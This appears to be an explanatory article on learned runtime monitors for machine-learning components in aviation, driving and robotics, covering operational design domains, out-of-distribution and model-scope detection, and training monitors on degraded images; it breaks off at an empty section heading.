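# Learned monitors that estimate the probability that a model's specification is violated

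## Specifications, assumptions and the role of a monitor

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from step-by-step instructions written by an engineer. Before deploying the model, its developers test it and sometimes prove mathematically that a system containing it will stay safe. Both kinds of evidence depend on assumptions, for example that the camera lens is clean, that the weather looks like the weather in the training images, and that the vehicle responds to its controls as the simulation predicted. A monitor is a separate component that runs beside the model doing the task (the primary model) and raises an alarm when such an assumption seems to have failed or when the primary model seems to have stopped doing what it should. Many monitors are themselves trained models, so their output is an estimate, at best a probability that something in the primary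 model's specification no longer holds.

Aviation shows why people want monitors. Large passenger aircraft have a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the industry has come fairly close to it by specifying and checking every component. A neural network has no comparable record of specified and checked parts, as Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Good results on a finite test set may mean little for inputs the set does not cover, and they do not show whether the network has learned to find runways or relies on an accidental regularity in the images. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that an AI system does its job safely within its declared operational domain. According to Valentin and colleagues' summary, EASA's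 guidance lists the model's input, output and internal representation as things to monitor in flight.

### What a specification contains

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) specifies a runway detector, for example. A camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the ground ahead during the approach. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a geometric calculation turns the corners into a position for the aircraft. The specification states the conditions in which the detector must work and what it must do in them.

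Engineers call a written set of operating conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. Here, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, within 4 degrees of the centre line on either side, and on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The runway must carry standard markings and lie wholly within the picture. Only one runway may fit the description, a condition that Cappi and colleagues added because an object detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways is the right one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which describes monitors built for the same task, adds clear daylight without fog or rain.

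The required behaviour is that the predicted box contains the whole runway with a set margin of pixels. To measure this, Dario and colleagues divided the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two cover together. They accepted a box only if this ratio was at least 0.7, while most applications use a threshold of 0.5.

Assumptions about position are easy to express in numbers, but "no fog" is harder because the detector receives only pixels. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating weather into image properties such as contrast and brightness, with a rationale for each translation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on turning operating assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its learned part.

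### Assumptions and safety properties

An assumption is the part of a specification that concerns inputs and surroundings. A safety property is a statement about the system's behaviour that must stay true, for instance that a taxiing aircraft keeps within 8 metres of the centre line. It is tempting to think that a system outside its assumptions is a system in danger. It need not be, and the reason is a matter of logic. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the relation as an implication:

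(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the analysts' mathematical model, x is their data, and Ĝ is the guarantee they established for m and x. The real system is w, its surroundings are e, and G is the guarantee for the real system. The assumption A is a claim about u, which stands for m, x, w and e together. If Ĝ and A both hold, so does G. If A is false, the aircraft may still land perfectly, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. Similarly, a test score predicts performance in use only while the inputs there resemble the test data, and fog can make them differ.

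In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, for example, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues verified a model of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle's sonar-based distance estimates stay within an error bound and that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts. Murky water can break the first assumption and a strong current the second, and the vehicle may then hit an obstacle despite the proof. The proof also assumes that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle, but when the detector has already detected one, that assumption doesn't affect what happens next.

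Ruchkin and colleagues report confidence that the assumptions hold, so the probability of a violation is one minus their figure. If the confidence is 0.9, the probability of a violation is 0.1. Since safety follows whenever the assumptions hold, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most 0.1 and may be far lower. However, the calculation leaves out any assumption that nobody thought of, so the bound is reliable only if the list of assumptions is complete.

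Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, argue from industrial experience that a single wrong output does not lead directly to a hazardous event, because designers of critical systems remove single points of failure. They worry more about a model that keeps producing wrong outputs, because other faults then have time to occur alongside the errors.

### Where assumptions come from

Many assumptions are somebody's decision. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center flew a drone in place of an air taxi and used a camera to look for people on the landing site. Their operational design domain (ODD) for the person detector covers altitudes of 20 to 50 metres and speeds up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of its normal angle. They chose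 these values from the available training data and engineering judgement, not because anything in particular changes just above 50 metres.

Verification can also derive an assumption. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. They analysed the controller and the aircraft's motion without the network, allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and computed which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the line. The result is the weakest assumption, which rules out no more than safety requires given what the monitor can observe. It permits some inaccurate estimates. For example, when the aircraft starts on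 the centre line and heads straight, three different estimates all make the controller continue straight ahead, so two of them are wrong but harmless. At the coarsest setting, the assumption is a state machine with seven states, small enough to run as a monitor on the network's outputs. However, as runs get longer, the probability that TaxiNet violates the assumption tends towards 1, so a monitor of this kind will almost certainly interrupt the aircraft eventually.

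Many assumptions are never written down. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Over half of the labels they assigned concerned modelling, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even where the systems used them. The training data contains further unstated assumptions, which may not match the written ones. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway images against the approach limits in their written operational design domain (ODD), only 64% fell within the limits. They removed the rest before training.

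### Fixed rules and learned monitors

A fixed rule is enough to check an altitude limit, since it only has to compare the altimeter reading with the limit. Engineers can verify and certify such rules, which is a serious advantage. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a rule compares it with the robot's braking distance. A rule like this doesn't work for a car that must stop for pedestrians but only slow slightly for other vehicles, because neither the laser measurement nor a raw pixel value shows which of the two is ahead.

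The runway detector needs both kinds of check. Dario and colleagues assumed satellite positioning and motion sensors on board, and a rule compared the sensor readings with the approach limits. That rule cannot detect fog. Whether an image is too degraded for the detector depends on thousands of pixels together and on how this particular network processes them.

Fixed rules are still an option here. Kaakai and Raffi set limits on brightness and blur for a Renault system that inspects welds. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, the rules caught between 90% and 100% of the images with medium or heavy degradation, but they also raised many false alarms. Dario and colleagues derived their limits from the training images instead. They measured brightness, saturation, disorder and the amount of edges in each image, fitted a statistical distribution to each property, and flagged any new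 image that fell in the extreme tails. Fully learned monitors go beyond hand-picked properties and learn which patterns in the input, or in the primary model's internal activity, are associated with problems.

A more basic reason so many monitors estimate probabilities is that a precise assumption can depend on a quantity the system cannot observe. Ruchkin and colleagues, for example, state one of their assumptions as |D_T − D_O| ≤ ε, meaning that the true distance to an obstacle differs from the observed distance by no more than a small ε. The vehicle needs a detector because it has no access to D_T, so it can only judge how likely the assumption is to hold.

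### The loop, the threshold and two kinds of error

A monitor computes a score for each new input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The raw score must be calibrated before it can be read as a probability. Something else then has to act on the alarm, which is of little use if no safe response exists. Torens and colleagues describe an aviation standard in which a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. For an aircraft on approach, the obvious recovery is to abandon the landing. Other systems switch to a backup sensor, brake, or call a person. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a human driver may be unable to take over fast enough, that an emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous, and that simple controllers that work without learned perception are hard to design.

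A missed violation is a violation on which the monitor raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm when nothing is violated. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. Dario and colleagues measured both on 2,212 runway images, counting each image the detector got wrong as a violation. They used three monitors in series, one for the operational design domain (ODD), one for images unlike the training data and one for signs of error inside the detector. Per thousand images, the detector was wrong on about 202, of which the monitors caught 97 and missed 105. The monitors also rejected 311 images per thousand that the detector had handled correctly. Only about 24% of the alarms therefore pointed to an error, compared with 20% if images had been picked at random.

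That result is poor, partly because of what was counted as a false alarm. An aircraft outside the approach limits violates an assumption even if the detector draws a perfect box around it, so an alarm from a monitor of that assumption is correct. Anyone reporting a false alarm rate needs to state which violation the monitor was meant to detect.

The base rate, or how often violations occur where the monitor is used, matters just as much. If a monitor catches 90% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of other inputs, about 82% of its alarms are correct when one input in five is a violation. When one in a thousand is, fewer than 2% of the same monitor's alarms are correct, and crews would soon learn to ignore them.

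### Why not improve the first model instead?

When a monitor can tell that the primary model is wrong, developers should sometimes build that information into the primary model. Ferreira and colleagues recommend storing the inputs that a monitor flags and using them for retraining. They also describe networks that learn to predict and to abstain at the same time, which can improve performance, though changing the abstaining part then requires retraining the whole network. But there are several ways in which a separate monitor can have information that the primary model lacks or cannot use.

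A monitor often has an easier task than the model it watches, partly because detecting an unfamiliar input is different from detecting a wrong output. A driving model with no category for dogs cannot label a dog correctly, but a monitor only has to detect that something is unfamiliar. The same applies to blur. Under the heaviest defocus blur in the tests by Dario and colleagues, the runway detector failed on 61.6% of images. Training on blurred images might prevent some of these failures, but enough blur removes the detail from the picture. The check on four image properties flagged every image at this blur level, including those on which the detector had succeeded, so it was detecting abnormal images rather than wrong boxes.

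A monitor may also use sensors that the primary model doesn't. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that compare a model's reading of a street scene with laser measurements, or use a second camera to find objects that a detector missed. The designers could feed these signals to the primary model instead, which would probably improve it, but they would lose their independent check. This approach suits tasks that involve geometry, but a laser can't help determine what a sign says.

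A monitor can also use information from earlier moments. If it keeps the last few seconds of data, it can detect that a runway appears and vanishes from frame to frame, which a detector that processes one image at a time cannot do. Kaakai and Raffi propose checking the recent past for oscillations and extrapolating trends into the near future, though they had built only the part that checks the present. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a learned monitor that uses a sequence of observations to predict whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

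Finally, the monitor can be trained on data that did not exist when the primary model was trained. Developers can run the finished primary model, record where it fails and train the monitor on that record. Ferreira and colleagues cite a monitor for self-driving cars that learned from the sequences leading up to earlier disengagements. Retraining the primary model on the same record would remove some of its mistakes but quite possibly introduce others, and the monitor would need a new record to learn those.

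A monitor needs information that is independent of the model it monitors. Kaakai and Raffi make it a design principle that the monitor and model should not share a dangerous cause of failure, and the runway tests show what happens when they do. Under the heaviest random noise, the detector failed on 816 of every 1,000 images, and the monitor that used the detector's internal features caught 47 of those failures.

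## What a monitor is trained to detect

A monitor can target unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs, or inputs outside the written operating conditions. An input can be a violation under one of these definitions and acceptable under the others. In tests by Dario and colleagues, a check on image properties rejected all of the noisiest runway images, while a monitor that used the detector's internal features caught few of the errors on them. The results differ so much because the first targets unfamiliar pictures and the second targets wrong outputs.

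### Three sets of inputs

X is the set of all inputs the primary model could receive, such as all possible camera images. Each detection target is the set of inputs outside some subset of X.

For the operational design domain (ODD), the subset contains the inputs that meet the written conditions. For example, an image taken 4 nautical miles from the runway violates these conditions because the runway detector's limit is 3 nautical miles.

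The in-distribution set, D_ID, contains the inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and all other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). A perfect OOD monitor would output m\*(x) = 0 for every x in D_ID and raise an alarm, m\*(x) = 1, for every OOD input.

The model scope depends on the primary model itself. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write f for the model and Ω(x) for the true answer, and define the scope as

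D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect model-scope monitor raises an alarm exactly when x lies outside the model scope D_f. For a detector that draws boxes, "equal" has to mean "close enough", such as the 0.7 overlap that Dario and colleagues required. Replacing the network with another trained on the same data changes D_f but not D_ID.

The model scope is precisely defined, but real monitors can only approximate it while the system is running. Checking whether an input is in scope requires the true answer, which the model is there to supply. For a task with two possible answers, a perfect model-scope monitor would amount to a perfect classifier, since reversing the model's answer at every alarm would correct every error.

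D_ID has a different problem because its boundary is vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These results don't show at what brightness the images stop being in-distribution. Researchers usually simply count the official test images as in-distribution and some other collection as out-of-distribution.

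### Where the sets overlap

Dario and colleagues draw D_ID inside the ODD, because developers should collect training data that matches the written conditions. In practice, training data can include images that violate the ODD and omit conditions that satisfy it. Over a third of the public runway training images broke the approach limits, so some ODD violations would be in distribution for a network trained on all of them. A clear daylight approach to a desert airport would satisfy the written conditions but be out of distribution for a network trained only on runways surrounded by grass.

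A network can misclassify familiar inputs and correctly classify unfamiliar ones. The network that Guérin and colleagues tested labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship, and it misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set. It also correctly classified a photograph of a cat at the highest brightness setting. A perfect OOD monitor would accept the network's wrong answer on the frog and reject its correct answer on the cat.

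This second kind of disagreement does not occur when the input belongs to a class the model has never learned. A classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog" cannot classify an image of a frog correctly, so the image is both OOD and outside the model scope.

Adversarial images, which an attacker has altered imperceptibly to cause an error, are harder to categorize. Guérin and colleagues group them with OOD inputs because someone has changed the data, while Dario and colleagues count them as errors on familiar inputs. In both schemes, they are outside the model scope whenever the attack succeeds.

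### What each monitor reads

An ODD monitor mostly reads metadata and sensors other than the one that feeds the model, such as satellite positioning, motion sensors and a clock. An OOD monitor, in the strict sense that Dario and colleagues propose, reads the input data and compares its statistics with those of the training data. A model-scope monitor reads the primary model's internal layers or its output. It might use the model's confidence score, the disagreement among several models, or an inconsistency such as a runway detected in one frame but not the next.

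Much of the literature does not follow this division. Many published "OOD detectors" read the primary model's internal features, and Dario and colleagues reclassify them as model-scope monitors because an unusual pattern of features can come from either an unusual input or a misreading of an ordinary one, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also criticize these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a model's uncertainty and the distance between feature patterns measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution, and that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors.

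Guérin and colleagues classify methods less strictly. They treat OOD and model scope as two ways of evaluating a monitor, so the same detector can be tested against either. This view seems more useful for choosing a monitor, because a method's label is a poor guide to how many of the model's errors the method will catch.

The distinction between the ODD and the training distribution is also less clear than the definitions suggest. EASA's current definition of an ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, includes the distribution of the operating parameters as well as their ranges. On that reading, a drone may be outside its ODD if it spends its whole flight at an altitude that is permitted but rare in the training data.

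### Range checks and image statistics

Even a simple range check can require some calculation first. Torens and colleagues built a monitor for the drone that searches a landing site for people. Satellite positioning gives the drone's height above an idealised ellipsoid rather than the ground, so the monitor looks up the terrain height at the drone's position on a map, subtracts it, and compares the result with the limits of 20 and 50 metres. It also compares speed and camera angle with their limits.

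The person detector performed much better within the limits. In a labelled sample of images from all the flights, it found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images within the limits, it found 87% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct. However, the team had deliberately made some flights far outside the limits, at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the detector performs just outside them, such as at 52 metres.

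For OOD inputs, Torens and colleagues reduce each image to four numbers. Brightness is the average greyscale pixel value divided by 255, which gives a figure between 0 and 1, and saturation is a similar average for colour intensity. Entropy measures disorder, and they use it as a substitute for contrast:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, and the sum runs over all 256 levels. Entropy ranges from 0 for a picture in a single shade of grey to 8 for one that uses every level equally often. Dividing by 8 puts it on the same scale as the other numbers. The fourth number is the share of pixels that an edge filter marks as edges.

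As in the runway tests, the limits come from the training images. The team fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property and chooses a quantile beyond which they consider the data too sparse to trust the model. The monitor can flag an image if any property falls beyond its limit. If each limit excluded 1% of ordinary images independently of the others, the four together would reject about 4%, so adding properties increases the number of ordinary images rejected.

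A monitor can also miss faults if it leaves out a relevant property. When Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur, brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. Only the edge measure changed clearly, with a maximum of 0.01 on the blurred flight compared with a minimum of 0.1 on the flights within the ODD. A monitor without it would have accepted the blurred images. Setting separate limits for each property also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. To detect these, the team uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average while allowing for correlations between the properties.

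### Boxes around internal features

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, propose a monitor that reads the primary model's internal activity. They run the trained model on its training data and record the values of the neurons in a layer near the output for each input it classifies correctly. For each class, they sort the recorded values into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster, defined by the lowest and highest value of every neuron in that cluster. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts the model's prediction if the neuron values fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

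Their toy example has two classes, A and B, and a layer of two neurons. On the training inputs of class A, the first neuron ranged from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39, and these ranges define A's box. Class B's box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If a new input produces the values (0.03, 0.35) and the network answers "A", the monitor accepts the answer because the point lies in A's box. If the values are (0.2, 0.4), it rejects any answer because the point lies in neither box. If they are (0.4, 0.5), it rejects the answer "A" because the point lies in B's box.

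A false alarm on an ordinary input means that the boxes are too tight or the training data is too sparse. Developers can enlarge the boxes, but the monitor will then accept more errors. Missed violations come from the empty space inside a box. For example, the monitor accepts the point (0.04, 0.39), a corner of A's box, even though no training input occupied it. Clustering helps because several small boxes enclose less empty space than one large one.

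Boxes and quantile limits are both one-class detectors, meaning that developers fit them only to normal examples and treat anything that falls outside as suspect. For a quantile limit on brightness, every training image counts as normal, whereas Henzinger and colleagues fit their boxes only to images that the network classified correctly.

### Unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for errors

Researchers commonly evaluated monitors by how well they detected out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, assuming that a model does well on data like its training data and badly on other data. Guérin and colleagues tested this assumption under ideal conditions. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of OOD images: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three with adversarial attacks. They ran the resulting 27 datasets through two network architectures.

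The researchers knew which images were out-of-distribution (OOD), so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught. Even with new classes, the case most favourable to OOD detection, the median recall was below 0.93, meaning that the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the cases. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, and it also rejected many of these images that the network had classified correctly.

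The 7% figure depends on the mix of images, and an ordinary deployment could be much less favourable. Suppose 1 input in 100 belongs to a new class and the model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the model gets all 100 new ones wrong, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 errors on new inputs, or about 17% of the 595 total.

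The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors, the box monitor caught the largest share of the networks' errors but had no such lead at detecting OOD images. A developer who wants to catch errors could easily pick the wrong monitor by relying on an OOD ranking.

They recommend fitting a monitor only on training data that the primary model handles correctly, as Henzinger and colleagues had done. A misclassified image tends to have unusual internal features, so including it stretches the box. Excluding these images raised the box monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision, the share of alarms that pointed to a real error, stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The improvement was consistent across the 54 combinations of dataset and network but small, which is unsurprising given that one of the networks had misclassified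 only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

### Harmful and harmless change

Work published in 2026 adopted the distinction and altered it. Dario and colleagues made model scope one of three categories of monitor. Valentin and colleagues kept a similar name but changed the meaning: for them an input is out of scope if the internal features on which the model relies are absent. They break the activity of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns and record which are active (a_j = 1) and which are not (a_j = 0). The monitor then computes

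p = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j)

where σ converts any number into a probability, b is zero or negative, and no weight β_j is negative. The result is the probability that the input is in scope, so the probability of a violation is 1 − p. An image that activates none of the relevant patterns gets a p of at most 0.5, and each active pattern can only raise it.

With 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 at separating pictures containing a runway from crops of the same scenes in which all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The test didn't measure whether the monitor detects badly placed corners, which a network can produce even when the picture plainly shows a runway.

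Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to detect only harmful changes. Their primary models receive a table of labelled examples together with new rows and predict the missing labels without retraining. The monitor briefly retrains the model's last stage to contradict the model's original predictions on a batch of new rows, while keeping its answers correct on a small labelled set of familiar rows. If the batch is also familiar, these aims conflict and the error on the labelled set stays high. If the batch has shifted in a harmful way, the aims conflict less and the error falls. The monitor raises an alarm when the error is lower than in almost all trial runs on familiar batches.

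Across 14 datasets, this monitor detected harmful shifts at least as well as its competitors and raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The mathematical argument for it covers only extreme shifts and requires a condition that did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where the team estimated it. The case for moderate shifts therefore depends on the experiments. The monitor assesses whole batches, so an alarm doesn't identify which rows the model got wrong.

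Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) show most clearly, in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, how badly a monitor can confuse change with failure. They had AI agents write and improve programs that then ran unattended, and used monitors to call the agent back when something went wrong. In Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, they ran 40 finished programs under 25 changes to the game. A program counted as failing under a change if it kept less than half of its original score over ten episodes. By this definition, the programs failed in 295 of the 1,000 pairs of program and change and still worked in the other 705.

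The general monitor is a one-class detector. It uses 20 normal runs of a program to learn the lowest normal number of rescues and the usual range of statistics such as how often each type of object moves, appears or vanishes. It raised an alarm on 97% of the changed pairs in which the program failed and 73% of those in which the program still worked, but on only 3% of unchanged episodes. The monitor was therefore very good at detecting that the game had changed, but the program failed in only 36% of the changed pairs that triggered an alarm.

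Using the rescue count alone lowered the alarm rate on working pairs to 10%, but it also caught only 65% of the failures. The rescue count can be used only when a program can observe its own success. In another test, programs compiled a daily report from several applications and could not tell whether the report was correct. In that test, the general monitor raised an alarm on 36% of the failing pairs and 37% of the working ones, which is no better than chance.

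### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Despite these results, one good reason to watch for unfamiliar inputs is that failures are hard to collect. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, studied robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations. A single robot program for placing a square on a peg failed in several ways: the square slipped out early or late, landed tilted, or never left the table. Gathering examples of every kind of failure is expensive and sometimes impossible, and a classifier trained on the known kinds may miss a new one.

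Xu and colleagues train their monitors on successful runs only. One of the methods they test, random network distillation, starts with two networks whose weights are random. They freeze one and train the other to reproduce its outputs on data from successful runs. The monitor's score is the squared difference between the two outputs. The score is low on data similar to the training data and tends to rise on unfamiliar data, where the second network hasn't been trained to match the frozen one.

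The advantage of needing no examples of failure comes from one-class training more than from the OOD target, since the box monitor needs none either. A monitor that reads only the input can reject an image before the primary model processes it, while one that reads internal features has to wait for the model to run.

If the specification assumes that inputs resemble the training data, an alarm on an unfamiliar input is correct even when the model's output is right. Whether the alarm is worth acting on depends on how disruptive the response is. Cao and colleagues simulated ten-day deployments of programs that add and remove servers, in which conditions changed early on. The programs delivered 63% of their normal value without repair and 89% when the general monitor called an agent to repair them, even though many of the calls were unnecessary. The same rate of needless alarms would be hard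 to accept in an aircraft, because aborting a landing is far more disruptive than calling a repair program.

Several recent systems use unfamiliarity as one signal among others. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* reports that a small safety model for language models, combined with an unfamiliarity detector, beat a safety model 20 times larger. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines evidence from runs of unfamiliar observations with high uncertainty about the robot's next action, because robots can often cope with inputs that are only briefly or mildly unfamiliar.

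## Training a monitor on degraded inputs and simulated failures

A monitor needs labelled examples of the primary model's successes and failures to learn which unfamiliar inputs the model still handles well. It cannot learn this from normal examples alone. Because real failures are rare and the correct answer is unknown during deployment, developers produce failures themselves. They can degrade inputs whose correct answers they know and measure when the primary model starts to fail, or run the whole system in a simulator and record when it violates a safety property.

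### The York method

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) sets out a seven-step method for training a monitor on damaged inputs. The team demonstrated it on a network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs of speed-limit signs into seven speed limits. The network reads 98% of undamaged test images correctly.

In step 1, developers list the factors likely to harm the model's performance and write a transformation that imitates each one. Vardal and colleagues chose haze and blur. They argue that a monitor doesn't need to tell rain from fog or spray, as long as it responds to their combined effect on the image. For haze, they mix every pixel with a fixed colour:

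x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original pixel, C is the haze colour and ε is the intensity, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a picture filled with the haze colour). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose a pixel on the red rim of a sign is (200, 40, 40), the haze is a light grey of (220, 220, 220), and ε is 0.4. The red value becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 220 = 208, and the other two become 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 220 = 112. The new pixel, (208, 112, 112), is a dull pink. Haze multiplies the difference between any two pixels by 1 − ε, so the sign's black digits stand out less from their white background. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and ε controls how far the averaging spreads.

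In step 2, developers apply every combination of intensities to a clean dataset. Vardal and colleagues used the 4,110 photographs in the classifier's test set, which avoids the misleadingly high accuracy a network would show on images it was trained on. Five levels of haze and five of blur give 25 combinations, including one that leaves the images unchanged, for a total of 102,750 images. After looking at the results, the team lowered the maximum intensity to 0.8 for haze and 0.6 for blur to avoid unrealistic pictures. Each added factor multiplies the number of images, so a third factor with five levels would have produced more than half a million.

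In step 3, developers run the primary model on each degraded dataset and record its accuracy. In step 4, they turn each accuracy into a label, using thresholds that should come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle. In the example, the car drives normally if accuracy is at least 70%. Between 40% and 70%, it limits its top speed so that it has more time to collect images of each sign. Below 40%, it stops or hands over to a person. Of the 25 combinations, 15 were labeled normal, seven reduced-speed and three stop. Vardal and colleagues assumed these thresholds for the demonstration, and developers doing a real safety analysis might well reject a "normal" class in which the classifier misreads up to three images in ten.

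Step 5 is to pool the labelled images and split them into training and test sets, here of 82,200 and 20,550 images. In step 6, the team trained a second neural network to predict the label from the image alone, without tuning its design much. In the step 7 tests, the network was 92% accurate over the three classes. In use, this monitor would receive the same images as the sign classifier and output an operating mode for the car.

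### What the 92% measures

All 25 datasets are the same size, so 60% of the images are labeled "normal", and a monitor that always answered "normal" would be 60% accurate. Reducing the error rate from that baseline's 40% to 8% is a substantial improvement. However, overall accuracy is a weak guide to performance on the most dangerous class, which makes up only 12% of the images. A monitor that never told the car to stop could still be 88% accurate. The class proportions also reflect the chosen intensity levels rather than how often drivers encounter fog, so the monitor's scores would need a base-rate correction before anyone could read them as probabilities.

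A more important limitation is that every image carries the label of its group. If the classifier reads 75% of the images correctly at some combination of haze and blur, all 4,110 images at that combination count as normal, including the roughly 1,030 that it misreads. A monitor that reproduced the labels perfectly would raise no alarm on any of them. At a combination with 35% accuracy, about 1,440 correctly read images would be labelled "stop". The monitor therefore learns to recognise bad conditions rather than individual misread signs. Its target resembles an operational design domain (ODD) whose boundary depends on the primary model's performance. If developers retrain the sign classifier, they have to measure its accuracy again and may need to relabel the images and retrain the monitor.

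Group labels suit the decision the car has to make because fog lasts for many frames, and an average over 4,110 images measures its effect much more reliably than a single reading. For the same reason, Vardal and colleagues suggest that a monitor could wait for several high-risk inputs before warning. If a single misreading is dangerous, developers can change step 4 to label each image by whether the classifier misread it. This would make the monitor's task harder, because two almost identical images can get different labels.

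The monitor's errors also depend on the accuracy thresholds in step 4. Vardal and colleagues note that different thresholds could cause the monitor to miss more high-risk outputs or raise more false alarms.

### Photographs on both sides of the split

The team's description of its data split raises a further doubt about the 92%. They pooled the degraded images that shared a label, shuffled them, and put 80% into the training set and 20% into the test set. Each photograph exists in 25 versions, so a typical test image would have about 19 other versions of the same photograph in the training set. This is called leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the model during training and the test overstates how well the model will do on new cases. Here, the monitor could rely on details of a photograph that it had already fitted at other levels of haze. The team also used five-fold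 cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing with a different fifth of the data held out each time, but this removes the leakage only if all versions of a photograph stay in the same fifth.

The source of the photographs may make the problem worse. They come from the *GTSRB dataset*, a German collection whose training archive is grouped into tracks of 30 pictures of one physical sign, according to its web page. The numbers of images per speed limit in the York experiment (720, 750, 450 and so on) are all multiples of 30, which suggests that the test pictures have the same structure. If so, the 102,750 images show only 137 physical signs, each in 750 versions. Developers can avoid the problem by assigning each physical sign to training or testing before they degrade any images.

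The published figures are not enough to determine how much the leakage raised the score. The effect may be small, since haze and blur look much the same on any sign. But the test also used the same 25 combinations as the training, so even a clean split by sign would not have measured performance at intermediate levels or under a new kind of damage. Developers can test for this by leaving whole combinations out of training. Vardal and colleagues call their experiments initial and plan to use more realistic damage, especially damage that varies across the image. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the formula treats every pixel the same way.

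### Later monitors trained on degraded images

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a monitor for driver-assistance cameras that handles more kinds of damage, twelve in all, including fog, motion blur and an obstructed lens. Labelling these in real driving footage is very expensive because several effects can occur at once and the footage rarely comes with a measurement of how severe each one is. The researchers therefore degraded images artificially and took the labels from the settings they used. The labels give the severity of each effect on a scale from 0 to 1 and, where relevant, mark the affected pixels. Location matters because dirt on one part of the lens can hide a pedestrian while the rest of the picture remains usable.

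These labels describe the image and do not depend on any primary model's accuracy. A monitor trained on them could serve several models, but developers would still have to measure the severity at which each model fails, as the York method does in step 3. Without that measurement, they risk rejecting images the model could handle, as in the runway tests by Dario and colleagues.

*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) develops the idea of a reduced operating mode, like the York car's lower top speed. When a monitor detects poor image quality, an object detector switches from a mode designed for the most accurate predictions to one designed to find as many of the objects as possible. This should make false alarms less disruptive than they would be if the only response were to stop.

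### Labels from simulated runs

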